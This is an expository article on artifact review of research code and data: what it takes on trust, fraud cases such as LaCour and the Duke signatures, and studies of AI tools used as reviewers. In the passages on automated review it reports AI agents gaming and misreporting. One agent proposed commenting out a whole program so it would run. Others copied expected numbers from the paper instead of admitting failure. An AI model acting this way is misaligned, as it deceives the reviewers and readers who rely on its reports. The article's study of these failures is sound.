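# Checking research for honest error and for manipulated results: artifact review, human fraud cases and AI research agents

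## What artifact review checks and what it takes on trust

Artifact review checks that a research paper's code and data are available, that the code runs, and that it produces the numbers in the paper. The artifact is the package of programs, data files and instructions under review. In computer science, the review is usually called artifact evaluation and is done by a committee of volunteers, many of them doctoral students and postdocs. At some journals in economics, ecology and statistics, a data editor or reproducibility editor does much the same job.

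Artifact review began in 2011 at ESEC/FSE, a software engineering conference. Shriram Krishnamurthi, who designed that first round with Carlo Ghezzi, later explained its purpose with Jan Vitek in *The Real Software Crisis*, published in Communications of the ACM. They wanted repeatability, meaning a test of a paper's claims that takes little effort, usually rerunning the accompanying software. Authors submitted 14 artifacts in 2011, and seven met expectations. By 2021 the yearly total across computer science had reached 614, according to *Artifact Evaluation for Distributed Systems* (Saleh Sedghpour, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2024).

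Artifact review assumes that authors want errors found and that they supply true data and a true account of what they did. This is a reasonable assumption for most papers, but not when an author has invented the data. It may also be unreasonable when the author is a research agent (an AI system that plans, runs and reports research with little human direction) whose developers have optimized it toward positive results. In either case, how much readers can conclude from a passed review depends on what the reviewers examine.

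### From submission to badge

At OOPSLA (2019), a programming-languages conference, authors could submit an artifact once their paper had passed the first round of peer review. They sent an overview, a link to the files and a hash, a short code computed from the files that reveals any later change to them. The overview contained a setup guide that should take a reviewer no more than 30 minutes, followed by step-by-step instructions for repeating the experiments. Authors also listed which of the paper's claims the artifact supported and which it did not, with reasons.

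Reviewers worked in two rounds. In the first, called "kick the tires", they followed the setup guide to see whether the software compiled and ran, but ignored the results. Authors had four days to answer questions and send small corrections. In the second round, reviewers followed the remaining instructions, compared the output with the paper, and judged whether the authors' list of claims left out anything important. They could also change the inputs to find the artifact's limits. The committee rejected nine of 44 artifacts, typically because the packaging never worked or because benchmarks or baselines (the rival tools a paper had compared its own with) were missing.

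A paper that passes gets one or more badges on its first page. Many venues use the set that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) defines:

- Available: the files sit in a permanent public archive. Nobody need have evaluated them, and cTuning, a foundation that publishes rules for artifact reviewers, accepts something as simple as the data behind the figures.
- Functional: the artifact is documented, consistent, complete and exercisable, in the wording that sysartifacts' *Badges* reproduces from ACM.
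- Reusable: the artifact is Functional, and its documentation and structure are good enough for other groups to build on.
- Results Reproduced: people other than the authors have obtained the main results, partly with the authors' own artifact. Under the rules in sysartifacts' *Available Badges* committee members do this themselves, within an agreed tolerance.

ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) describes a further badge, Results Replicated, for when a team gets the same result with artifacts it built independently. The four badges in the list all depend on files that the authors chose and supplied.

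Data editors follow a similar routine. The American Economic Association (AEA) Data Editor's *Guidance on testing replicability of code* describes the one used at the AEA. Staff first work out whether they can get the software, the data and enough computing time. If they can, they run the code. If they cannot, they only read it, though they may test whether the authors' instructions for getting the data work. *Overcoming barriers to computational reproducibility* (Hornung, Németh and colleagues, 2026) compared nine journals and found that only five had someone independent run the code.

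Confidential data weaken the check further. Hornung and colleagues advise authors who cannot share their data to include synthetic data with similar properties, and cTuning likewise asks for proxies in place of proprietary data. A reviewer who runs the code on such a substitute learns that the code works but does not see the observations behind the published result.

### Rules for authors who cooperate

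The rules of artifact review are based on the assumption that reviewers and authors cooperate. cTuning urges reviewers to tell authors about problems immediately, through an anonymous channel, so that the authors have time to solve them, and says its philosophy is to help artifacts pass. Solal Pirelli, who co-chaired the review at the EuroSys 2022 systems conference, wrote in SIGOPS's *Artifact evaluation, present and future* that evaluators work "in cooperation with authors" and that the process is less adversarial than peer review. His committee gave reviewers and authors ten days to get every artifact running. The reviewers found bugs that forced small changes to some papers' results, but they did not find any claim to be invalid.

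Artifact review is designed so that failure carries little stigma. The OOPSLA chairs wrote that an artifact's rejection should not cast doubt on the paper and meant only that reviewers had been unable to reproduce everything they sought. In the founders' scheme, authors could submit an artifact only after their paper was accepted, and the review could not reverse that acceptance. Krishnamurthi and Vitek called this a compromise they needed to get the process approved at all. In one year of the software-testing conference ISSTA, according to the blog post *Should we reject papers with bogus artifacts?*, reviewers were largely unable to reproduce the results of three of the ten accepted papers with artifacts. The programme committee knew about two of the three before it met and accepted them anyway, because it had agreed to count only positive artifact reviews so as not to discourage submissions.

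Journals are a little stricter. The AEA Data Editor's review has four possible outcomes, from acceptance to "revise and resubmit". The last is for critical shortcomings, such as numerical differences that might change a paper's conclusions. Even then, the editors work with the authors to fix the problem. A manuscript can also go back to its referees, but the editor reported that this had never happened.

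*The SORTEE guidelines for data and code quality control* (Pick, Allen and colleagues, 2026) sets a six-stage standard for data editors in ecology, from archiving the data properly to reproducing the results from the archived code. It says that data editors are not gatekeepers and "will rarely themselves detect errors or fraud". Verifying the actual data, for instance to detect fabrication, is not part of their job.

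It is sensible for artifact reviewers to help authors, since the process is voluntary and most failures are missing files and broken installations. The drawback is that nobody treats a failed review as a reason to scrutinize the authors more closely.

Some founders of artifact review, and some authors who submit artifacts, did consider dishonesty. In the debate between Krishnamurthi and Noble (2013), Krishnamurthi listed what the community might learn from evaluating artifacts. He began with what he called the most negative interpretation, that evaluation increases honesty and decreases outright fraud. He added that a paper built around an artifact perhaps deserves some suspicion if nobody can evaluate that artifact. Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues report that some researchers submit artifacts to convince reviewers that they obtained their results in good faith, "at least during the analytical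 phase". Pick and colleagues expect open data to make fabrication harder, and to make it much easier to detect later, once other people can examine the file.

These arguments about deterrence and later scrutiny are both plausible. A fabricator who must deposit data has to produce a complete, internally consistent file, where once a table of averages would have been enough. But the benefit comes from publishing the file, and only if someone with a reason to be suspicious examines it. The reviewer who reruns the code adds little to that benefit.

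### What each kind of problem disturbs

An honest error is an unintended mistake that the author would correct if shown it. It often creates a mismatch between parts of the artifact, or between the artifact and the paper. For example, a script may call a missing file, or a table may hold a number from an older version of the analysis. Rerunning the code exposes these mismatches, but not a wrong formula that was already in the code when the authors wrote the paper, because the code returns the same wrong number every time. To find that error, someone has to read the code, a task that Pick and colleagues call code review and leave outside the data editor's role.

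Fabrication means inventing data, while falsification means altering or omitting real data or results so that the record is untrue. *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025) makes the same distinction between creating fake data and altering real data. Fabrication leaves the code untouched, so the genuine script runs on the invented file and its output matches the paper exactly. The artifact lacks full provenance, the documented path from the source of the data to the reported result, because the first part of that path lies outside it. Whether artifact review can catch falsification depends on where the author made the change. If the author typed a better number into the manuscript, a rerun will contradict it. If the author wrote a line of code that drops inconvenient subjects, a careful reader can find it. If the author changed values in a spreadsheet before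 depositing it, the artifact is internally consistent and the rerun succeeds.

The law separates research misconduct from error by the author's state of mind. In the United States, the Office of Research Integrity oversees misconduct cases in research supported by the Public Health Service. Its rule, ORI (2025), covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and excludes honest error and differences of opinion. It also defines reckless conduct as indifference to a known risk of any of the three. Rerunning the analysis can't reveal the author's state of mind, because a file missing twenty rows looks the same whether they were lost to a spreadsheet slip or deleted on purpose.

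P-hacking is trying several analyses and reporting only those that reach statistical significance, the conventional cutoff for treating a result as more than chance, without disclosing the others. The reported analysis is real and its script works, but the artifact omits the analyses that did not reach significance. A reviewer who follows the authors' instructions has no reason to notice that they are missing.

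Post-hoc selection is the wider practice of choosing which run, model or outcome to report after seeing the results; p-hacking is its statistical form. Good reproducibility practice can make it harder to notice. Hornung and colleagues advise authors to fix the seed of the random number generator, the starting value that determines every random draw, so that others get identical output. But an author can also try fifty seeds and fix the one that gave the best result, and that run will reproduce exactly on every reviewer's machine. To find the other forty-nine runs, a reviewer would need a record of the work. For a research agent, that record may exist as an execution log, which lists its actions, code runs and outputs step by step.

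### How much a pass is worth

If sound and manipulated papers pass a check equally often, a pass doesn't change the odds that a paper is manipulated rather than sound, however much work went into the review. In general, the odds after a pass equal the odds before it, multiplied by the pass rate of manipulated papers and divided by the pass rate of sound ones.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 papers are sound, 15 contain a coding error and 5 are manipulated. Sound papers pass artifact review 95% of the time, since a few fail on packaging. Papers with a coding error pass 40% of the time. The manipulated papers have consistent files and working code, so they pass as often as sound ones.

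| Invented example | Papers | Pass rate | Papers that pass | Share of all papers | Share of passing papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80 | 95% | 76 | 80% | 87.6% |
| Coding error | 15 | 40% | 6 | 15% | 6.9% |
| Manipulated | 5 | 95% | 4.75 | 5% | 5.5% |
| Total | 100 | | 86.75 | 100% | 100% |

The review does what its designers wanted by cutting the share of papers with errors from 15% to 6.9%. The manipulated share rises slightly, from 5% to 5.5%, because removing papers with errors leaves a smaller total. The odds of a paper being manipulated rather than sound stay at 1 to 16.

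The result depends on the assumed pass rate for manipulated papers, which is open to dispute. If manipulators were sloppy and passed only 60% of the time, their share among passing papers would fall to 3.5%. If they took more care than honest authors and passed 99% of the time, it would rise to 5.7%. If every author whose artifact fails could fix the problem and pass on a second attempt, errors would drop to 6 papers in 100, but manipulation would return to 5 in 100.

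### Automated review

Volunteers for artifact review are running short, and several groups now want language models to take over part of the work. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that EuroSys 2025 needed 98 committee members. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-stage toolkit for security research. RATE scores a paper's text and setup file for signs of reproducibility. PREPARE gives an AI agent a command line in an isolated container, where it tries to install and run the code. ASSESS checks the paper's text for known flaws of method.

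Heye and colleagues report over 72% accuracy for the first two stages together, measured against an earlier study in which people tried to run the same code by hand. But about 74% of the 126 artifacts did not run, so a program that always answered "does not run" would have scored slightly higher. Pass rates are more informative. The combined stages passed about 27% of the artifacts that ran for human testers and 12% of those that did not, a weak separation. RATE alone did not separate the two groups, passing 95% of the runnable papers and 96% of the others. The agent in PREPARE used GPT-4o mini, a small model well behind those of 2026, so a newer one might do much better.

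Wu and colleagues tested a more structured system, ArtifactCopilot, on 60 artifacts from software engineering conferences. It chose exactly the same badges as human adjudicators 70.56% of the time. That is respectable, since two of the researchers at first agreed on only 54.2% of the badges when they reviewed 24 other artifacts with a draft of the same scoring guide. The guide also addresses a hazard peculiar to automated reviewers. During development, Heye and colleagues' agent once proposed commenting out an entire program so that it would run without errors. Under Wu and colleagues' rules, an artifact that needs a change to its algorithm or core data processing cannot earn the Functional badge, and only output the reviewer has generated counts as evidence.

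Neither system tests whether the data are genuine. The guide behind ArtifactCopilot scores documentation, setup, execution, support for the paper's claims and reusability, so a well-documented fabricated dataset would do well on all five. ASSESS comes closer to checking more than whether the code reruns, and it detected seven common flaws with high accuracy. It could not cover sampling bias or data snooping (using information in training that a deployed system would not have) because its 30 example papers offered too few contrasting cases. These two flaws are more closely related than most to the problem of selected results. Heye and colleagues expect that authors will rarely plant hidden instructions to fool the tool, because of norms of scientific integrity.

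## Reanalysis of Reinhart and Rogoff's debt study and the Duke cancer signatures

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a short paper on whether countries grow more slowly when their governments owe a lot. They sorted 20 advanced economies, year by year, into four groups by the ratio of public debt to GDP. For 1946–2009, average growth was between 2.8% and 4.1% in the three lower-debt groups and −0.1% in the group with debt above 90% of GDP. Politicians who wanted to cut public spending cited the paper widely. Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the US House of Representatives passed, cited it as the only evidence of how high debt affects growth.

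Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, at first could not reproduce these figures. *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) explains that Reinhart and Rogoff had put their country data online with full source notes, but had not said which series, years and methods they used in the paper. The three asked for the working spreadsheet and received it on 4 April 2013. With it they could come very close to the published numbers and see how Reinhart and Rogoff had calculated them.

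### One formula and two disputed choices

The spreadsheet formula that averaged growth across countries mistakenly covered only rows 30 to 44, though the list ran to row 49. This left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The same error affected the paper's longer sample, which goes back to 1790.

The formula error affected the high-debt group less than its later fame suggests. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90% of GDP in the postwar period, and the spreadsheet already left out the Australian and Canadian years that qualified. The error therefore removed only Belgium from that group, which had 25 high-debt years with growth averaging 2.6%.

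Herndon and colleagues also objected to two choices. Reinhart and Rogoff had excluded the first postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when all three had high debt and, on average, healthy growth. They had also averaged each country's growth within a debt group before averaging across countries, so a country counted the same however many years it had spent in that group. The United Kingdom's 19 high-debt years, with average growth of 2.4%, had the same weight as New Zealand's single remaining year, 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6%.

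Herndon and colleagues calculated what each of these did to the high-debt average, alone and in combination:

| Postwar calculation, debt above 90% of GDP | Mean growth |
|---|---|
| All available years, every country-year counted equally | 2.2% |
| Formula error only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight per country only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years and equal weight per country | 0.3% |
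| Both choices and the formula error | 0.0% |
| As above, with New Zealand's −7.6% miscopied as −7.9% (published figure) | −0.1% |

The formula error lowers average growth by 0.3 percentage points, whether or not the exclusions and the weighting are also present. Those two have little effect separately but lower the average by 1.9 points together, because together they give one bad year in New Zealand a seventh of the weight in the average. The other six countries in the published figure average about 1.2%.

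Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error on the night they received the critique. In their first statement, which appears in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, they called it a "regrettable slip" that did not significantly affect their central message. In a longer reply on 25 April, *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013), they "adamantly" denied the two other charges. They pointed out that they had always given more weight to medians, which a single extreme year hardly affects, and that their medians were close to those of their critics. On the weighting, they quoted the econometrician James Hamilton, who thought it unjustified to conclude that their method was deeply flawed or that the alternative was obviously better.

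Reinhart and Rogoff can reasonably defend weighting countries equally. Growth in one year resembles growth in the next, so 19 years of British data do not contain 19 times as much information as one year, and Herndon and colleagues acknowledge this. They objected that the paper never justified giving one year in New Zealand the same weight as 19 years in Britain.

Reinhart and Rogoff partly conceded the criticism about excluded years. *Errata* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2013), their formal erratum of 5 May, first corrects the formula, which raises the postwar high-debt mean from −0.1% to 0.3%. It then restores New Zealand's data for 1948 and 1949, whose omission it treats as a coding mistake because the authors' own summary table had listed those years as included. This raises the mean to 1.0% with the original growth series for New Zealand, or to 2.0% with a different series they had used in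 a later paper. The second figure is close to the critics' 2.2%, even though it keeps the disputed weighting. The corrections changed the median less. With the formula fixed, it was 1.9%, against 2.9% in the group below, so the authors could still say that growth was about one point lower above the 90% line. With the newer New Zealand series, the gap shrinks to 0.4 points.

Nothing in the spreadsheet suggests bad faith. The formula dropped countries by their place in the alphabet, and Herndon and colleagues call those omissions random. Reinhart and Rogoff also left out Spain for 1959–80 because their sources conflicted, although those years of low debt and fast growth would have strengthened their argument. They handled the formula error as authors are expected to under artifact review, supplying the file when asked and publishing a correction within a month. The dispute stayed bitter, and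 in October 2013 Rogoff (2013) was still accusing the critics of misrepresentation and selective omission.

Even so, a rerun of the file would have returned −0.1%, and the paper would have passed, like the 40% of papers with coding errors that pass in the invented example above. No outsider could read the formula before April 2013, and the paper described its methods in too little detail for anyone to recompute the averages from the country data and ask why they differed.

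### Rebuilding the Duke signatures

In 2006 Anil Potti, a cancer researcher at Duke University, and his colleagues reported in Nature Medicine that they could predict which chemotherapy would work for a given patient. They started from the NCI60, a panel of human tumour cell lines that the US government uses to test chemotherapy drugs. For each drug, they picked the most sensitive and most resistant cell lines, found the set of genes, known as a signature, whose activity differed most between the two groups, and trained a model on those genes. The model could then classify a patient as likely to respond or not, based on the gene activity of the patient's tumour.

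Doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted to use the method, and two biostatisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, tried to help them but could not get it to work. The papers did not describe the data processing in enough detail to repeat it, so the pair used public data and the published figures to infer what the Duke group had done, an approach they call forensic bioinformatics. They published some of their objections with a colleague in 2007. *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) gives the fullest account.

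The first problem was that published gene lists were off by one row. For the drug cisplatin, the Duke group had published a list of 45 gene measurements that supposedly separated sensitive cell lines from resistant ones. When Baggerly and Coombes plotted those measurements, they saw no separation. When they instead plotted the next row of the data table for each one, the two groups separated clearly. They then worked out which cell lines the Duke group must have used, ran the group's own software on them, and reproduced the published figure exactly. The software had used the right numbers, but the published list gave the wrong gene names for them. Several lists in the 2006 paper had the same shift.

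The second problem was that the "sensitive" and "resistant" labels were swapped. For doxorubicin, the 2006 paper tested its predictions on 122 leukaemia patients, counting 23 as sensitive and 99 as resistant. The public data sets it cited had 94 sensitive patients and 28 resistant ones. The labels in the training data were also reversed. The sensitive group included NCI/ADR-RES, a cell line named for its resistance to adriamycin (another name for doxorubicin). Baggerly and Coombes compared 12 published sources on ten drugs and found at least one reversal for every drug they could check more than once. A reversal is more serious than a misnamed gene because a model trained on reversed labels recommends a drug to the patients it is least likely to help.

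The shifted gene lists and the reversed labels both looked like common mistakes. A list shifts by a row when someone deletes a cell or pastes names beside a table that has a header line. Labels get reversed when software codes the groups as 0 and 1, as the Duke software did, and the user forgets which is which. Baggerly and Coombes had seen similar accidents in other groups' work. In one data set from 2002, deleting a single Excel cell had put the wrong annotation on about a third of the data. The row shift also had no obvious benefit for the Duke group, since it made their gene lists look worse to anyone who tried to use them. Baggerly and Coombes wrote of well-meaning investigators who argue in good faith for the wrong treatment.

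Other findings were harder to explain as slips:

- Four of the 45 entries on the cisplatin list did not come out of the software even after the shift. They included measurements of ERCC1 and ERCC4, DNA-repair genes that the Duke group had singled out as a biological reason to believe the signature. Two of the four were not on the type of chip used in the experiment, so nobody could have measured them there.
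- Only 84 of the 122 doxorubicin test samples were distinct. One appeared four times, labelled sensitive once and resistant three times. The group replaced the file with a list of 95 samples, of which 80 were distinct and six carried both labels.
- A signature for temozolomide came with a figure identical to the one for cisplatin.
- Papers that labelled the cell lines in opposite directions for the same drug both reported predictions better than chance. Unless the reversal affected only the figures, at least one of them should have predicted backwards.

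The cyclophosphamide case is the most useful example for reviewers who rerun code. A later Duke collaboration had used the signatures to predict which breast cancer patients would respond to treatment. The statisticians who had drawn the published accuracy curve gave Baggerly and Coombes the table of predictions behind it. The two reproduced the curve exactly from that table, with an accuracy score of 0.943 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, so a reviewer who received only the table and the plotting script would have passed the paper. But when Baggerly and Coombes rebuilt the predictions from the patients' gene data, as well as the description allowed, the score was 0.348.

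Baggerly and Coombes also ran the NCI60 method without the errors, and its predictions were no better than chance. This result is the evidence that the science was wrong, regardless of anyone's motives. Potti and his senior colleague Joseph Nevins had answered the 2007 criticism by calling their approach "reproducible and robust" and insisting that the labels were accurate. Meanwhile, a trial in advanced lung cancer was using the signatures to assign patients to cisplatin or pemetrexed, and the pemetrexed labels were reversed.

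### From error to misconduct

Duke suspended its trials in the autumn of 2009, after the new criticism, and commissioned an outside review. The reviewers supported the approach, and the trials resumed early in 2010. In July 2010 The Cancer Letter, a specialist newsletter, reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. That report led Duke to suspend the trials again, and they never resumed. Potti resigned that November, and the retractions began. Nature Medicine retracted the 2006 paper in January 2011.

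Bradford Perez, a medical student working with Potti, had raised concerns much earlier, in 2008, about how the group tested its predictors, and took his name off its papers. Unlike Baggerly and Coombes, he had access to the laboratory's daily work, and he gave his warning before their 2009 paper. The Cancer Letter made his account public only in 2015.

In November 2015, the federal Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had claimed in a grant application that six of 33 patients had responded to the drug dasatinib, when only four patients had enrolled and none had responded. It also found that he had altered data sets to make predictors look more accurate, in part by reversing patients' recorded responses. Potti settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

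The enrolment figures are the clearest proof of falsification, because a misaligned row could not turn four patients into 33. They came from records that no journal would have asked Potti to deposit. The public data had shown that labels were reversed, but not why, and the federal finding does not settle which of the reversals that Baggerly and Coombes found were deliberate. Potti's false claim to a scholarship led the university to stop treating the dispute as a technical disagreement between honest groups, although it proved nothing about the data. Two years of published statistical criticism had not changed the university's position.

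### How many coding errors people and AI tools find

Herndon's group and the two Houston statisticians were unusually persistent. The best evidence of what ordinary checkers find in a day is a randomized experiment by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. At seven events between February and November 2024, they assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. Each team received a published social science paper with its data and code and had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results, look for coding errors and propose two further tests of the findings. The organizers already knew of errors in the papers but had not made them public.

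The human-only teams could not use AI. The AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. The AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were asked not to look at the paper, the code or the data themselves. The main models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the chosen results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce | 82 | 93 | 180 |
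| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

A major error was one that could in theory affect the paper's claims, such as a wrongly built variable. People working without AI found more than twice as many major errors as people working with it. That gap is statistically significant, though barely so until the researchers adjust for team composition and event. The differences in minor errors are not significant. AI-led teams found fewer errors than the others but raised no more false alarms.

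The 103 teams missed an average of 85% of the known errors. AI-led teams missed about 15 percentage points more than human-only teams, which implies that the human-only teams missed about four in five. Yet 94% of the human-only teams had reproduced the results. The organizers had checked beforehand that the code ran and returned the chosen numbers, and teams could get those numbers without fixing any errors, so a team that matched them learned almost nothing about whether the code was right.

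Limited effort may explain some of this. Participants became co-authors however well they did, and seven hours is short for an unfamiliar paper with a large body of code. But they knew they were supposed to look for errors, and a reviewer following a setup guide may not know that.

The AI results on reproduction are out of date. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the data and code of 54 papers, with names and titles removed, and asked them to reproduce 221 specific results. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of them right, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Claude Code got every result right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%. Much of the difference arose because Claude Code fixed every missing package and broken file path it met, while Codex gave up on 17.8% of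 the tasks.

These scores are not directly comparable with the 37% for AI-led teams in 2024. The papers were different, and Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that were identical in three manual runs, plus ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Still, the improvement is too large for selection alone to explain. GPT-4 mostly had to work in ChatGPT's own Python environment on papers whose code was written for other software, whereas the newer agents could install what they needed and keep debugging until the code ran.

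The ten impossible tasks are a better test of how an agent would do as a reviewer. Without the paper, both agents recognized all ten as impossible. With the paper's PDF in the folder, Claude Code's score fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents sometimes took the expected number from the text instead of reporting that they could not compute it. When a prompt pressed them to match the published results, Claude Code scored 70% and Codex 60%. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the failure is serious in a checker, and artifact reviewers normally have the paper.

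Neither score measures whether an agent finds errors. An agent that ran Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet as it stood would report −0.1% and earn full marks. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) uses a more promising design, in which agents never see the original code or results. They receive the data, a description of the methods and tables with the numbers blanked out, and write the analysis from scratch. On 48 papers that people had already verified as reproducible, the three best agents got the sign of a coefficient right more than 85% of the time, and their estimates fell within the original 95% confidence interval more than 70% of the time. The best agent ran GPT-5.4.

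Such an agent, given the country data and a full account of the method, would have had no reason to leave out Belgium. But it would also raise many false alarms. These papers had all passed human verification, and up to three in ten coefficients still fell outside the interval. Kohler and colleagues attribute most of the mismatches to incomplete descriptions of methods in the papers, and a smaller share to the agents. Someone would therefore have to investigate each mismatch before calling it an error.

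An agent of this kind would find the Duke label errors harder to catch. It starts from the least processed data in the authors' package, and the labels in the doxorubicin file were already reversed. Baggerly and Coombes caught the reversal because they looked beyond Duke's posted file and consulted the public records of the cell lines and the leukaemia patients.

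## LaCour's survey and Toner-Rodgers's company data

The Duke files described real patients and cell lines, so Baggerly and Coombes could compare them with records kept elsewhere. In two later cases, no outsider could confirm that the data had a real source. Michael LaCour, a doctoral student in political science at UCLA, published survey results that he could not trace to a survey. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, wrote about data from a company that his paper did not name. Even if every step of the analysis is correct in such a case, a reader can't tell whether anyone collected the data.

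### The canvassing study

*When contact changes minds* (LaCour and Green, 2014), published in Science in December 2014, reported that a single doorstep conversation could change a voter's mind about same-sex marriage. The second author, Donald Green of Columbia University, was well known for field experiments. Supposedly, gay and straight canvassers had spoken to 972 voters for about 20 minutes each, and the voters had answered what looked like an unrelated online survey before the visit and several times after it. Andrew Gelman, a statistician quoted in *Fake Science, Real Consequences* (Healy, 2015), was struck by the size of the reported effect, which was 0.4 points on a five-point scale immediately and 0.8 after nine months.

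David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students at Berkeley, wanted to run a canvassing study of their own. While planning it, they noticed that respondents' answers in LaCour's data were steadier than in any other panel survey they had seen, and that the response rates were unusually high. More than 12% of the voters invited had joined the survey, and nearly 90% of those had answered again later. The two set their doubts aside and launched a pilot on 6 May 2015. About a week after they wrote to 13,878 voters in the Miami area, roughly 100 had signed up, less than 1%.

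On 15 May they contacted uSamp, the survey firm they believed had recruited LaCour's respondents, to ask how it had done so well. According to *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015), the firm said that it did not know of the project, had never employed the person they asked for, and was not able to do much of the recruitment that LaCour's paper described.

Broockman had come close to this discovery before. In December 2013 he had asked the same firm about running a similar survey, but had not mentioned LaCour. A year later he tested whether the changes in people's answers followed a normal distribution (the bell curve that random noise often produces), which would have suggested that someone had generated them. The test wrongly came out negative because he forgot that the answers had to fall between 0 and 100. He raised his concerns with about a dozen friends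 and advisers, and most discouraged him from pursuing them. On the day the firm answered, he and Kalla went back to the data.

### Eight irregularities

The study's main measures were the five-point question on same-sex marriage and a feeling thermometer, on which people rate their feelings towards a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). LaCour's file held repeated answers from 11,948 voters in two studies, supposedly recruited in different parts of Los Angeles County. Broockman and Kalla brought in Peter Aronow, a political scientist at Yale with expertise in statistics. The three listed eight irregularities and cautioned that none was conclusive on its own.

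They put most weight on the first wave of thermometer scores, which matched those in the Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project (CCAP), a 2012 national survey. To compare two sets of scores, they calculated the share of people at or below each point on the scale in each set and took the largest gap between the two shares. The gap between LaCour's voters and the CCAP was 0.9 percentage points, small enough to arise by chance. For surveys from Philadelphia, Miami and the American National Election Studies, the gap was between 17 and 28 points. For the Californians in the CCAP, it was 6 points. The supposed sample of Los Angeles voters therefore matched the whole country much better than it matched California.

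The data from LaCour's two studies also matched too closely, given that neither used a random sample. Thermometer scores had the same distribution in both studies, overall and among people who gave the same answer on same-sex marriage.

The later waves were also suspicious. Thermometer answers normally vary from one survey to the next, because few people can say whether their feelings are a 70 or a 76. In Study 2's control group, which no canvasser visited, each later wave had a correlation of 0.96 or 0.97 with the first, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation in Study 1 was even higher, but Broockman and colleagues set it aside because an early draft of the paper explained that respondents had seen their previous answer already filled in. The changes in Study 2 followed a bell curve, and none of the 3,160 later answers fell far outside it. In a real survey, at least one person would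 probably have misread the scale or changed their mind dramatically.

People also favour round answers, especially 50. In LaCour's control group they did so only once:

| Study 2 control group | Answers | Exactly 50 | Exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 1,203 | 231 (19%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Second wave | 1,039 | 34 (3%) | 38 (4%) |
| Third wave | 1,055 | 23 (2%) | 38 (4%) |
| Fourth wave | 1,066 | 20 (2%) | 45 (4%) |

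Random noise would produce both changes. It would move nearly everyone who had answered 50 to a nearby number and push some of the lowest scores below zero, and someone would then have to reset those scores to 0.

Once you knew a person's answer in the first wave, knowing the second did not help you predict the third. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that a change in the survey's layout after the first wave stopped people from choosing 50. The quirks of the new layout would have given the later waves something in common beyond what each shared with the first.

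This pattern is hard to reconcile with a real panel. In a real panel, the first wave contains measurement error just as later waves do, so two later waves should resemble each other at least as closely as either resembles the first. If each later wave is instead the first wave plus fresh noise, the correlation between two later waves should equal the product of their correlations with the first. The correlations that Broockman and colleagues published give products of 0.932, 0.942 and 0.929 for the three pairs of later waves, and the actual correlations were 0.931, 0.941 and 0.934.

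The seventh irregularity is weaker evidence. Voters whom the canvassers reached had the same initial attitudes as voters they tried and failed to reach. Such groups usually differ, though Broockman and colleagues acknowledged that they don't always.

The eighth was a procedure that reproduced the other seven. They took the CCAP scores, filled in missing answers with 50, added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 8.4 points, rounded the results and reset anything outside the scale to 0 or 100. The output was statistically indistinguishable from LaCour's third wave. They could try this only because the replication files deposited for an unrelated paper included a copy of the CCAP data, which was not generally public. That copy lacked the question on same-sex marriage, so they could not check whether LaCour's answers to it also came from the CCAP.

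### A rerun that returned the published number

LaCour had posted his data in a public archive as replication files for the paper. Before listing the irregularities, Broockman and colleagues used these files to recalculate the main result of Study 2 and got exactly the published figure, a rise of 6.8 points on the thermometer among voters the campaign had reached.

They ran this check because LaCour might have uploaded the wrong file by accident, such as simulated data made for a course. The suspect file returned the paper's number, which made that explanation very unlikely. The rerun therefore helped the case against LaCour by tying the file to the paper, even though the study passed the check. LaCour later claimed that his study had met the replication standard, according to the Daily Bruin (2015), UCLA's student newspaper. He was right about this result if the standard is that the posted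 data return the published number.

The analysis had passed a check before publication. Green had asked Alex Coppock, a graduate student at Columbia, to help analyse the data. *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour* (Bartlett, 2015) quotes a November 2013 email in which Coppock told LaCour and Green that he had given the code "a thorough look" and found the analysis principled and straightforward. Coppock worked from what LaCour called the clean data, while LaCour kept the raw data to himself. Coppock told Bartlett that the paper had been vetted more thoroughly than most because Green wanted to be certain of such remarkable results. He also said that researchers are trained to suspect a fudged number, but that a wholly invented dataset is much harder to defend against.

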